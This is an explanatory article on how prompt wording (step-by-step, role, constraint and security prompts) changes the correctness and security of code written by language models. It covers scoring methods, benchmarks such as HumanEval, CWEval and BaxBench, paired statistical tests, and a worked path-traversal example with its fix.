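# How prompt strategy changes the correctness and security of code written by language models

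## Prompt strategies and the ways generated code is judged

A large language model is a program that continues text. Because its training data includes source code, it can turn a description in ordinary language into a working program. The prompt is that description plus any instructions around it, and a prompt strategy is a way of wording prompts that can be reused across tasks. Someone who wants a function can just describe it, or can also list constraints, assign the model a role, ask it to reason step by step, or demand secure code. People usually add these instructions in the hope of better programs, but in experiments some have raised the share of programs that work and others have lowered it, and a program that works can still be open to attack.

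### From prompt to program

A model writes code one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from everything in its context, meaning the prompt plus all that it has written so far. It picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, write the probability of a program Y, given a task description X, as a product over the program's tokens:

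P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × P(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token a model generates affects all the later ones, so a program that starts by importing a particular library will probably go on to use it. Most systems also pick tokens with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can give a correct program on one run and a faulty one on the next.

If the model writes some reasoning C before the code, the code depends on that reasoning too:

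P(Y | X) ≈ P(C | X) × P(Y | X, C)

The equality is only approximate because the model writes just one of many possible reasoning texts. Once that reasoning is in the context, it conditions the code just as the user's words do, so a sound step makes correct code more likely and a mistaken step makes it less likely.

How a model responds to a prompt also depends on its training. A base model only continues text. Codex, which OpenAI built in 2021 by training a GPT model further on public code, worked this way. Researchers gave it a function's header and description, and it filled in the body. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests, so a user can ask for the function directly. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, produces a reasoning trace before its final answer without being asked. Its code is therefore based on written reasoning even when the prompt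 is minimal, so a result from an instruction-tuned model may not apply to it.

### One task in seven wordings

Suppose a website keeps its users' files in one folder, `/srv/uploads`, and needs a Python function that returns the file a user names. The table shows seven ways to ask a language model for this function.

| Strategy | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Write a Python function `read_upload(name)` that returns the contents of the file called `name` in the folder `/srv/uploads`. |
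| Few-shot prompt | Two other small tasks with their finished code (say, counting the lines of a file and listing a folder), then the plain prompt. |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | The plain prompt, then: Let's think step by step. |
| Structured plan | The plain prompt, then: Before the code, write a plan in numbered steps. Label each step as sequence, branch or loop. Then follow the plan. |
| Constraint-based prompt | The plain prompt, then: `name` is a string and the result is bytes. Raise `FileNotFoundError` if there is no such file. Use only the standard library. |
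| Role prompt | You are a senior Python developer. Then the plain prompt. |
| Security prompt | The plain prompt, then: The code must be secure. No value of `name` may give access to a file outside the folder. |

The plain prompt, also called zero-shot, contains only the task description. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, from which the model can pick up the expected format and style. A chain-of-thought prompt asks for reasoning steps in any form before the code, whereas a structured plan requires the reasoning to follow a template. For the upload task, the plan might be to join the folder and the name, raise an error if no file exists there, and otherwise read the file and return its contents. This plan is reasonable, but it has no step that stops the function from reading files outside the folder, so code that follows it exactly will lack that protection.

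A constraint-based prompt adds requirements that the code must meet, such as types, edge cases, speed or style. A role prompt tells the model what kind of person to answer as. Security prompts vary the most in length. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) compared a prompt that only added the word "secure" to the request with one that listed protective measures against the specific weakness each task was likely to produce. It also tested a multi-turn strategy in which the model writes code, looks for security problems in it and then revises it.

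A prompt labeled with one strategy may also use another. In the same experiments, the role template told the model to act as a software security expert and to write secure code, and the chain-of-thought template also asked for secure code. A score for either template measures the combination, so the fair baseline for "think step by step" there is the short security prompt rather than the plain one.

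Chain-of-thought prompting was introduced in 2022 for tasks other than programming. In January, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added reasoning steps to the examples in a few-shot prompt and tested the method on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. In May, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the examples and added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". With that sentence, an OpenAI model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, another such set. None of the paper's twelve datasets involved writing code. There were reasons to expect the method to work for code too, since Wei and colleagues thought it applicable in principle to any task that people solve through language, and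 programmers do break problems into steps. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) also describes an earlier method, "scratchpads", which used intermediate computations with a particular focus on programs. But of the thirteen papers Tony and colleagues collected that introduced prompting techniques usable for code, only two had evaluated their technique on code generation. Wei and colleagues also found that small models did worse with a chain of thought than without one, and that problems needing a single step gained very little or lost. Many everyday coding requests, including the upload function, need few steps beyond that.

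### A correct program that leaks files

In reply to the plain prompt, a model could reasonably write this:

```python
from pathlib import Path

UPLOADS = Path("/srv/uploads")

def read_upload(name):
    return (UPLOADS / name).read_bytes()
```

A tester puts `report.txt` in the folder, calls the function with that name and gets the right contents back. The tester then tries a name that doesn't exist and gets an error, as expected, so the program passes.

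Suppose a user sends the name `../../etc/passwd`. In a path, `../` means the parent folder, so the operating system resolves `/srv/uploads/../../etc/passwd` to `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts, and the function returns it. The name `/etc/passwd` also works, because Python drops the upload folder when the second part of a joined path is absolute. The task description doesn't mention such names, so a tester working from it has no particular reason to try them.

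This weakness is path traversal. It has the number 22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered catalogue of software weaknesses, and MITRE's *CWE-22* entry rates the likelihood of exploitation as high. Among the remedies in the entry is to resolve the path to its final form and only then check it:

```python
def read_upload(name):
    path = (UPLOADS / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(UPLOADS.resolve()):
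        raise ValueError("outside the upload folder")
    return path.read_bytes()
```

A check alone is little evidence that code is secure. MITRE describes a faulty program that deletes only the first `../` from a file name. In the upload function, that would turn `../../../etc/passwd` into `../../etc/passwd`, which still leads out of the folder.

Code can also be secure but incorrect. A function that raises an error for every name leaks nothing but is useless. In *CWEVAL*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) give a program that does nothing as the extreme case of code that would pass if only security were checked.

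### How researchers score the code

The usual measure of correctness is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all tests. Kulal and colleagues scored programs this way in 2019. Chen, Tworek and colleagues adopted the method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) because the older practice of comparing a program's text with a reference solution worked badly. Very different programs can do the same job, and wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

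A single program per task gives a noisy score, so researchers often generate n programs for each task, count the number c that pass, and average c/n over the tasks. The same counts give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. If 4 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 for that task is 0.40 and pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or about 0.98. Pass@5 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs is correct. Best-of-n means drawing n programs and using a test or ranking rule to select one, and the result depends heavily on the rule. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one program each. With 100 programs per problem, it solved 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the tests themselves to select a program, but only 44.5% when they selected the one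 with the highest average log-probability per token under the model.

Security is harder to score. One approach is to use a static analyzer, which looks for defects in source code without running it. Common choices are Bandit, for Python, and CodeQL, for several languages. These tools are quick and need no tests, but they match patterns, so small changes in the code can defeat them. Peng and colleagues show a CodeQL rule that catches an unsafe check of a web address when the permitted domain is written directly in the check, but misses it when the domain is stored in a variable. They also report what they consider a false alarm, but the program CodeQL flagged would accept `attack-example.com` in place of `example.com`. The alarm therefore seems justified, and manual review is evidently fallible too. Analyzers may be good enough for ranking prompts. Tony and colleagues inspected 315 programs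 by hand and found strong agreement with Bandit (a weighted kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Bandit and CodeQL ranked the same prompts best and worst.

The alternative is an exploit test, which runs the program and attacks it. For the upload function, a tester would place a marker file outside the folder, call the function with names that lead to it, and fail the program if the function returned the marker's contents. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole web applications this way. A successful attack proves that the program is insecure, however its code looks. But a program that passes may still have a vulnerability for which nobody wrote an exploit, so scores from exploit tests are upper bounds on security.

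The secure-and-correct rate is the share of tasks whose program passes both the functional tests and the security tests. Vero and colleagues call it sec_pass@1, and Peng and colleagues call it func-sec@1. It can be far below pass@1. In the *CWEVAL* experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote a working program 75.4% of the time and a working, secure one 44.5% of the time. In *BaxBench*, attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs. OpenAI's o1 had the highest pass@1 in that benchmark, 60%, but three other models beat it on the secure-and-correct rate, and the best of them scored 35%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the change in ranking is a good reason to look at both rates.

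Tests of function and security have to run on the same tasks. Peng and colleagues checked a small model that other researchers had trained to write safer code. When function and security were measured on separate sets of tasks, the training had seemed to make the model's code safer without making it less correct. On tasks that tested both, the share of its programs that worked fell from 30.8% to 15.4% after the training, and the share that were both secure and correct fell from 13.8% to 7.4%.

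### The main benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with tests. Six of them supply much of the evidence on prompts:

- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each; Chen and colleagues released it in 2021.
- MBPP has 974 entry-level Python tasks from crowdworkers, with about three tests each.
- BigCodeBench has about 1,140 longer Python tasks, which Jin and colleagues describe as demanding complex instructions and varied function calls.
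- LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems with their release dates, which Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, gathered so that testers can restrict themselves to problems newer than a model's training data.
- CWEval has 119 security-critical tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWEs, with functional and security tests for each.
- BaxBench has 392 tasks, made by combining 28 web-backend scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, and judges them by functional tests and exploits. One scenario is a file-search server open to path traversal.

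The older benchmarks no longer separate strong models. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval in 2021, and by early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed 92%. Much of HumanEval has also leaked into some models' training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four recent base models and found that 6.7%, 9.1%, 73.8% and 96.3% of HumanEval's problems had leaked. The highest figure for MBPP was 9.2%.

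LiveCodeBench can test models on problems they haven't trained on only if it keeps adding new ones. Jain and colleagues saw the scores of several models drop sharply on problems published after the models' training data ended, a sign that the older problems were in that data. According to systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release stops at April 2025, before the current models. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) page lists the benchmark as saturated and archived, with a top score of 90.52%. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) keeps LiveCodeBench, along with versions of HumanEval and MBPP that have extra tests, only for comparison with earlier work. BigCodeBench, CWEval and BaxBench have been public since 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may have trained on them as well.

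Both problems tend to hide differences between prompts. A model that has memorised a solution can reproduce it under almost any wording, and if the plain prompt already passes 95% of the tasks, a better prompt can add at most five percentage points.

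## How to test whether a prompt improves code

A fair test changes only the wording of the prompt. Any difference between the programs then comes from the wording or from chance, and a statistical test can show how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model and record its exact version. Run both prompts in the same period, because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name.
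2. Fix the tasks before looking at any results, and keep the tests that decide the score out of the prompt.
3. Fix the decoding settings, such as temperature, and the output limit, which is the largest number of tokens the model may write in one answer.
4. Change only the prompt. If one strategy calls the model several times, give the other as many calls.
5. Run both prompts on every task, several times each.
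6. Extract the program from each answer by the same rule.
7. Run the functional tests and the security tests on that same program.

Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *CodeAssay*. They compared a standard prompt with a security prompt on 185 Python tasks and seven models. The two prompts differed only in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. Every model had the same output limit, and the researchers recorded why each answer ended. Two models didn't accept a temperature setting and ran at their provider's default, but this matters little because the study compares the two prompts within each model.

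Step 5 is the weak spot because it scored only one program per task and prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 91.4% of the tasks under each prompt, but not exactly the same tasks. A single run can't show whether the wording or chance caused the difference. A simple way to estimate the effect of chance is to run the plain prompt twice and count the tasks whose outcome changes.

The tests need checking too. When a second researcher reviewed 138 draft tasks for the benchmark, 28 had tests that required behavior the description never mentioned, and 59 had tests that a wrong program could pass. After repairs, Siddeeq and colleagues regraded 1,890 stored programs, and 9.0% of the verdicts changed. The overall pass rate only rose from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst model grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. Faulty tests could hide a difference between two prompts in the same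 way. They could also create one if the longer prompt mentions a requirement that the description leaves out.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs a plain prompt and an elaborate one on the same 164 tasks, once each, with these invented results:

| | Elaborate prompt passes | Elaborate prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt passes** | 100 | 30 |
| **Plain prompt fails** | 12 | 22 |

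The plain prompt passes 130 tasks (79.3%) and the elaborate one 112 (68.3%), a net loss of 18 tasks or 11.0 percentage points.

McNemar's test is the standard way to judge such paired results. It uses only the tasks on which the two prompts disagree, here b = 30 and c = 12. If the prompts were equally good, each of these 42 tasks would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 21 to 21. The statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

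χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (18 − 1)² / 42 ≈ 6.9

The 1 in the formula is a continuity correction, which adjusts for comparing whole-number counts with a continuous distribution. A value of 6.9 gives a p-value of about 0.009, meaning that two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about nine times in a thousand. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the formula without the correction, which here gives 7.7 and a p-value of about 0.006. Siddeeq and colleagues calculated the coin-toss probabilities exactly, which here would give a p-value of 0.008. The exact calculation is safer when few tasks change.

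The other 122 tasks don't enter the formula because both prompts had the same result on each of them. Adding a thousand tasks that both prompts solve would leave the statistic at 6.9 but shrink the net loss from 11.0 to 1.5 points. The unchanged tasks therefore affect the size of the loss but not the evidence for it, so a report should give both. For the invented data, a 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 3.4 to 18.5 points.

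*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compared prompt strategies on 154 tasks with ten runs each and entered all 1,540 results into McNemar's test. Runs of the same task are not independent, so a task that happens to suit one prompt can count ten times, and the p-value comes out too small. It is better to average the runs for each task first and then compare the 154 pairs of averages, for example by resampling the tasks many times and measuring how much the mean difference varies.

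The p-value of 0.009 also holds only if the tester tried one elaborate prompt. With a threshold of 0.05, twelve independent tests of prompts that change nothing would produce at least one "significant" result 46% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For twelve prompts the threshold becomes 0.0042, so 0.009 is no longer significant. Holm's method, which Siddeeq and colleagues used, is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, used in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), limits the expected share of false findings among the positive ones. With this method, 0.009 would pass if it were the third smallest of the twelve p-values. Comparing every pair of prompts requires many more tests. The 27 prompt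 conditions in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* allow 351 pairs for each model. Since part of the lead of the best of twelve prompts is probably luck, the tester should run that prompt again on new tasks before relying on the size of the gain.

A test can also miss a real effect. Even without a correction for multiple tests, the exact McNemar test needs at least six tasks to change result, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.05. In *CodeAssay*, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 183 of the 185 tasks with the standard prompt and 181 with the security prompt. These results could not have reached significance, so they provide little evidence about whether the security prompt does harm.

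### Effects that come from the measurement

Elaborate prompts often lead to longer answers, which are more likely to hit the output limit. In an earlier version of their study, Siddeeq and colleagues ran five of the seven models with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the limit cut off 36 answers, leaving code that Python could not parse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% with the security prompt, so the prompt seemed to reduce correctness. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it scored 91.4%, the same as with the standard prompt.

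A reasoning model can use up even a high token limit before it starts writing the program. In *GVS5H* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B reached a limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 generations, and 35 of the 500 contained no code. Its pass@1 was 66.8%, or 71.8% counting only the answers with code. Raising the limit to 250,000 tokens increased its pass@1 from 66.8% to 70.0%. Two GPT-5.6 models in the same experiment never reached the limit. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes a coding agent that used up its budget on reasoning in 16–20% of its turns and wrote no program in them.

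A missing program is a real failure for someone who works under the same limit, so it belongs in the score. The tester should also count these failures separately, because the remedy is a higher limit or shorter reasoning. Dropping the affected tasks is risky. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* kept only the 116 tasks on which all six of its conditions produced a valid result, with no timeouts or parsing failures. In a comparison of prompts, that rule would remove the tasks that failed because a prompt made the model reason for too long.

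Extracting code from a model's answer can miss the program the model wrote. A rule that takes the first block of code works for most answers to a plain prompt, because they usually contain a single block. A request for step-by-step reasoning may yield a short sketch before the full program, and the rule then extracts the sketch. Taking the last block fails when the model ends with a usage example. The tester should read a sample of failed answers from both prompts and, if the rule needs changing, apply the new one to all the answers.

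A program can fail because of the test setup rather than its code. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 120 failed C++ programs by hand. The model was at fault in 96 cases, but 22 programs needed libraries that the test machine lacked, and the testing software caused the other two failures. A prompt that encourages the use of outside libraries would look worse on such a machine than it is.

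Benchmarks that have leaked into training data can create an effect as well as hide one. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that almost every technique lowered the scores of the two strongest models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, in one case by 9.94 points. On programming contests held after the models' training had ended, no technique made a detectable difference. The review concludes that much of the loss is specific to HumanEval+. One possible reason is that a model recalls a memorised solution less reliably when unfamiliar instructions surround the task. Starting near the maximum score also contributes, because a model that solves 160 of 164 tasks can gain only four more, so random changes mostly show up as losses.

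Finally, two prompts may differ in more than one way, as the templates of Tony and colleagues did. The security prompt in *CodeAssay* added the word "security-conscious" to the model's role and also added an instruction to take measures such as validating all inputs and avoiding `eval`. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tests every combination of its wordings for output format, persona and urgency, so the effect of each can be estimated separately. With two additions, four prompts are enough: neither, each alone, and both.

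### What static analyzers miss

Security scores depend on the instrument even more than functional scores do. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked a sample of generated Python programs by hand and compared their own verdicts with those of three static analyzers and two language models. They sampled 44 programs, but the published counts cover 42, half of them vulnerable:

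| Detector | Vulnerable programs caught, of 21 | Secure programs wrongly flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Llama flagged every program in the sample as vulnerable, so its results don't help compare prompts.

The sample is small and comes from one model and one benchmark. CodeQL was more accurate in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), where a manual check of 40 outputs found it wrong about three, with one false alarm and two misses. That study used 41 CodeQL rules, 12 of them written for its test scenarios. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, CodeQL found 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. An analyzer seems to do well when someone has written rules for the weaknesses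 that the tasks invite, so the good agreement that Tony and colleagues found for Bandit may not hold on other tasks.

Hand labels can be debatable too. For example, Dai and colleagues say CodeQL wrongly passed a program that takes the name of a shell script from the caller and runs the script without checking it for malicious commands. But the task was to run the script provided. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on who is allowed to choose the script, which isn't specified in the task description.

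An analyzer can rank prompts incorrectly if it misses a larger share of vulnerabilities under one prompt than under another. This can happen because a prompt can change how the model writes a flaw as well as how often. Suppose two prompts each produce 40 vulnerable programs. With the plain prompt, 20 of them contain a pattern that the analyzer can detect, but with the security prompt only 10 do. The analyzer then reports half as many vulnerable programs for the security prompt, although the code is no safer.

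Two analyzers can give opposite results on whether a prompt made code more secure. Dai and colleagues tested PromSec, a method that keeps rewriting the prompt until a tool such as Bandit finds nothing to report. On one benchmark, the resulting code from two models scored as more secure than before in Bandit but less secure in Bearer. Since PromSec can use Bandit's findings as feedback, a better Bandit score is weak evidence that the code is more secure. A tester should judge a prompt with at least one tool that wasn't used to write it.

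### Findings per program and findings per line

Security prompts tend to make programs longer. In *CodeAssay* all seven models wrote longer code with the security prompt, by 2.4 to 16.8 lines on average. This matters when researchers divide the number of findings by the number of lines. Suppose two prompts produce the following code for the same 50 tasks:

- Plain prompt: 10 findings in 1,000 lines, or 10 per 1,000 lines.
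- Security prompt: 12 findings in 1,600 lines, or 7.5 per 1,000 lines.

The density falls by a quarter although there are two more findings than before. The extra 600 lines removed none of the original problems. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, and adding harmless lines elsewhere doesn't fix it. The share of programs with at least one vulnerability is therefore a better measure of security than density.

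For style, the choice between a raw count and a rate per line is less clear, because a longer program has more places for small violations. Siddeeq and colleagues found that the security prompt barely changed style violations per line, while a raw count would have shown a penalty mostly due to length. They also compared style only on tasks that a model had solved with both prompts. Otherwise, the prompt with which the model solved more of the hard tasks would have been judged on harder code.

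### Function and security on the same program

Broken code often gets a good security score. One reason is that an analyzer may be unable to process it. Peng and colleagues report that when they ran another benchmark's own analyzer on its 1,916 vulnerable code samples, it flagged only 562, because many were incomplete snippets with syntax errors or missing dependencies. Code can also lose its vulnerability because it no longer does anything. Dai and colleagues show a secure-coding method turning a working program with path traversal flaws into a few imports and an empty function. They examined many cases where insecure code had worked but the secure version no longer did its job. For each of the four methods they studied, the most common reason was that the vulnerable lines had been removed, which happened in 60% to 92% of cases.

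Separate averages for function and security can mislead because they don't show how many programs are both working and secure. If 60% of programs work and 60% are secure, the share that are both could be anything from 20% to 60%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, PromSec raised the share of programs that passed Bandit's security checks from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all functional tests and all three analyzers fell from 32% to 24%.

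The secure-and-correct rate avoids the problem, but it gives a program that fails one functional test out of ten the same score as an empty file. Dai and colleagues therefore propose a more lenient measure called SAFE, which gives an insecure program zero and a secure one (eʳ − 1)/(e − 1), where r is the share of functional tests it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests scores 0.38. SAFE suits developers who intend to finish the code by hand, while the stricter rate suits those who want to run it as it stands.

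Either measure needs tasks with both functional and security tests. In CWEval, Peng and colleagues wrote at least two reference solutions for every task, including a secure one that passes all the tests and an insecure one that passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test. Together, these solutions show that working code for the task can be insecure, that the tests detect the flaw, and that a program can avoid it without losing any function. The security tests include a time limit to detect code that an attacker could stall and a memory checker to detect C programs that read or write out of bounds. The task descriptions give no hints about security, so a tester can add a security request to the prompt as the only change.

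DualGauge has 307 tasks, each with functional and security tests, and runs them in Python, C++ and JavaScript. Each security test specifies an attack and an outcome that the attack must not achieve, and any defense that prevents the outcome is acceptable. Specifying this in advance avoids disputes like the one over the shell script.

Patir and colleagues also show why a program's output may not be enough to judge its security. They give two programs the path of a forbidden file, and both return nothing and exit normally. One rejects the path. The other tries to open the file and fails, but could leak its contents on a machine where the attempt succeeds. DualGauge therefore records which lines of the program ran and gives this record to a small language model, GPT-5 nano, which decides whether the program met the security requirement.

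GPT-5 nano has a narrower task than the language models that did poorly in Dai and colleagues' tests. It only has to judge a known attack from the evidence it is given, while they had to search for any vulnerability. On 307 hand-labeled verdicts, it reached an F1 score of 0.895, a measure that combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge. It was less reliable on code injection and SQL injection, though there were only five or six cases of each. In simulations, errors of this size almost never changed which model came first. Two prompts for the same model may have much closer scores than two models do, so a tester should still check by hand the tasks on which the prompts disagree.

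On DualGauge, GPT-5 wrote working Python programs for only 38.6% of the tasks and programs that were both working and secure for 14.8%. These scores are low partly because the task descriptions specify neither a function header nor an exact output format. Of 15 functional failures that the researchers examined, 14 were caused by the form of the output rather than a wrong computation. A prompt that happened to mention the expected format could therefore raise the DualGauge score considerably without making the code more secure. This is less likely with CWEval because it fixes the function headers, so it is better suited to comparing prompts, although it has fewer than half as many tasks.

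## Asking the model to think step by step

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt has raised some models' pass@1 on code and lowered others', in a few cases by more than ten percentage points. The same sentence helped a great deal with arithmetic word problems.

Research on other tasks gave some reason to expect less from step-by-step prompting in programming. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 published comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompts raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. But code generation was grouped with translation and dialogue in a broad category, and none of the 20 datasets in the researchers' own experiments required writing a program.

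Their explanation for the gains is more relevant to code than the averages are. They separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving the equations, and found that the written steps helped mainly with execution. Someone who asks for a program needs the model only for planning, because a computer will run the program. If this explanation is right, written steps should help most when the program is hard to work out.

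### Small models with and without instruction tuning

*Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on code. The researchers put the comment `# Think step by step before implementing` before each task and compared the results with those for the task alone. Their main models were Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. All models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and could write at most 512 tokens per answer. The tasks were all 164 from HumanEval, 500 from MBPP and 381 from LiveCodeBench. The researchers also tested larger Qwen models and a CodeLlama base model, but only on HumanEval.

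The table gives pass@1 in percent, without and then with the comment:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, base | 9.8 → 23.2 | 43.8 → 47.8 | 2.4 → 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 17.7 → 34.1 | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, base | 15.9 → 44.5 | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6 → 49.4 | 50.2 → 46.6 | 14.4 → 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 → 83.5 | | |
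| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, instruction-tuned | 84.1 → 86.6 | | |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, base | 9.1 → 6.7 | 29.8 → 27.6 | |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7 → 65.9 | 46.4 → 45.4 | 7.9 → 6.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B, base | 31.1 → 24.4 | | |

On HumanEval, the same comment raised the 1.5B Qwen base model's score by 13.4 points but lowered the instruction-tuned version's by 15.2. The instruction-tuned 7B model lost 0.6 points and the 14B model gained 2.4, though neither change is statistically significant. DeepSeek-Coder's scores didn't change significantly on any benchmark.

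Ghoshal and colleagues made 16 comparisons without correcting for their number. After Holm's correction, only the four results with p-values below 0.001 remain significant: the loss of the instruction-tuned 1.5B model and the gains of the three Qwen base models, all on HumanEval. The apparent loss of CodeLlama-7B (p = 0.022) is not significant after the correction, nor are the changes on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. For both 1.5B Qwen models, however, those changes go in the same direction as on HumanEval, which gives some support to the HumanEval results.

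The loss seems specific to this wording. The researchers also tried ten other comments on 82 tasks, half of HumanEval. The instruction-tuned 1.5B model solved 28 tasks with the step-by-step comment, the fewest of the twelve conditions. It solved 39 with no comment, 40 with "Plan your solution before coding" and 46 with "As an expert Python programmer".

### How much of the loss comes from truncation

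One possible cause of the loss is the 512-token output limit. For the instruction-tuned 1.5B Qwen model, the comment raised the average answer on HumanEval from 227 to 339 tokens. The paper reports the consequences as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| | No comment | Step-by-step comment |
|---|---|---|
| Answers cut off before a complete code block | 2 (1.2%) | 15 (9.1%) |
| Complete answers | 162 | 149 |
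| Complete answers that pass | 108 (66.7% of 162) | 78 (52.3% of 149) |
| Pass@1 over all 164 tasks | 65.9% | 47.6% |

Every answer cut off by the output limit failed, and the share of such answers rose by 7.9 points. If the model would otherwise have solved those tasks at its usual rate of 66.7%, truncation accounts for about 5.3 points (7.9 × 0.667) of the 18.3-point drop, and the other 13 points come from complete programs failing more often.

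The first figure depends on the truncated tasks being of average difficulty, and they may have been harder or easier. But even if the model would have solved all 15 of them, truncation would explain only 9.1 points, half of the drop. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents truncation as the mechanism behind the loss, while its appendix attributes roughly a third of the loss to truncation. A higher output limit would therefore have recovered only part of the loss, and the rest must have another cause, such as a mistake in the reasoning that the code then follows.

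These counts don't quite match the main results. Scores of 64.6% and 49.4% mean 106 and 81 solved tasks, a difference of 25, but the token data give 108 and 78, a difference of 30. Greedy decoding should produce the same programs each time, so something in the setup probably changed between the two runs. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to make truncation the main cause.

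Ghoshal and colleagues also use truncation to explain why the loss disappears in the 14B model. They report that 71.7% of its truncated answers already contained a complete code block. But under the definition in the appendix, an answer with a complete code block doesn't count as truncated, so the two analyses aren't directly comparable.

With the comment, the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder's average answer grew only from 169 to 171 tokens, so the model hardly responded to the request. Its score also barely changed, which shows that the comment had little effect but not whether written reasoning would help or harm this model. Ghoshal and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's instruction data contained less explanatory text than Qwen's, but they can't check this without access to the data.

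### Why the base models' gains are doubtful

The base models' scores without the comment are suspiciously low. The developers of Qwen2.5-Coder tested the same base models on HumanEval and published much higher scores in the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024):

| Base model | Ghoshal and colleagues, no comment | Ghoshal and colleagues, with comment | Qwen's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.8% | 23.2% | 43.9% |
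| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17.7% | 34.1% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 15.9% | 44.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 9.1% | 6.7% | 34.8% |

Even with the comment, every model did worse than in the developers' tests, so the gains may come from partly fixing a problem with the form of the answers. A base model may not stop when the function is complete, and one that is continuing a Python file is unlikely to write the markers that chat models put around code. Without the comment, 48.2% of the 1.5B model's answers reached the limit before they contained a complete block of code between such markers.

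Results with the other comments support this explanation. All eleven comments raised the 1.5B base model's score on the 82 tasks, including those that don't mention reasoning. The model solved 4 tasks with no comment, 13 with the step-by-step comment and 18 with "Use type hints throughout". If the gain came from reasoning, the comment about type hints should not have helped more than the step-by-step comment.

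The DeepSeek base model's scores are also odd. It solved 29.8% of the 500 MBPP tasks, but only 2.0% of the half that the researchers set aside for comparing comments. If both figures are right, it solved about 58% of the other half, and a random or index-based split is unlikely to produce such a gap.

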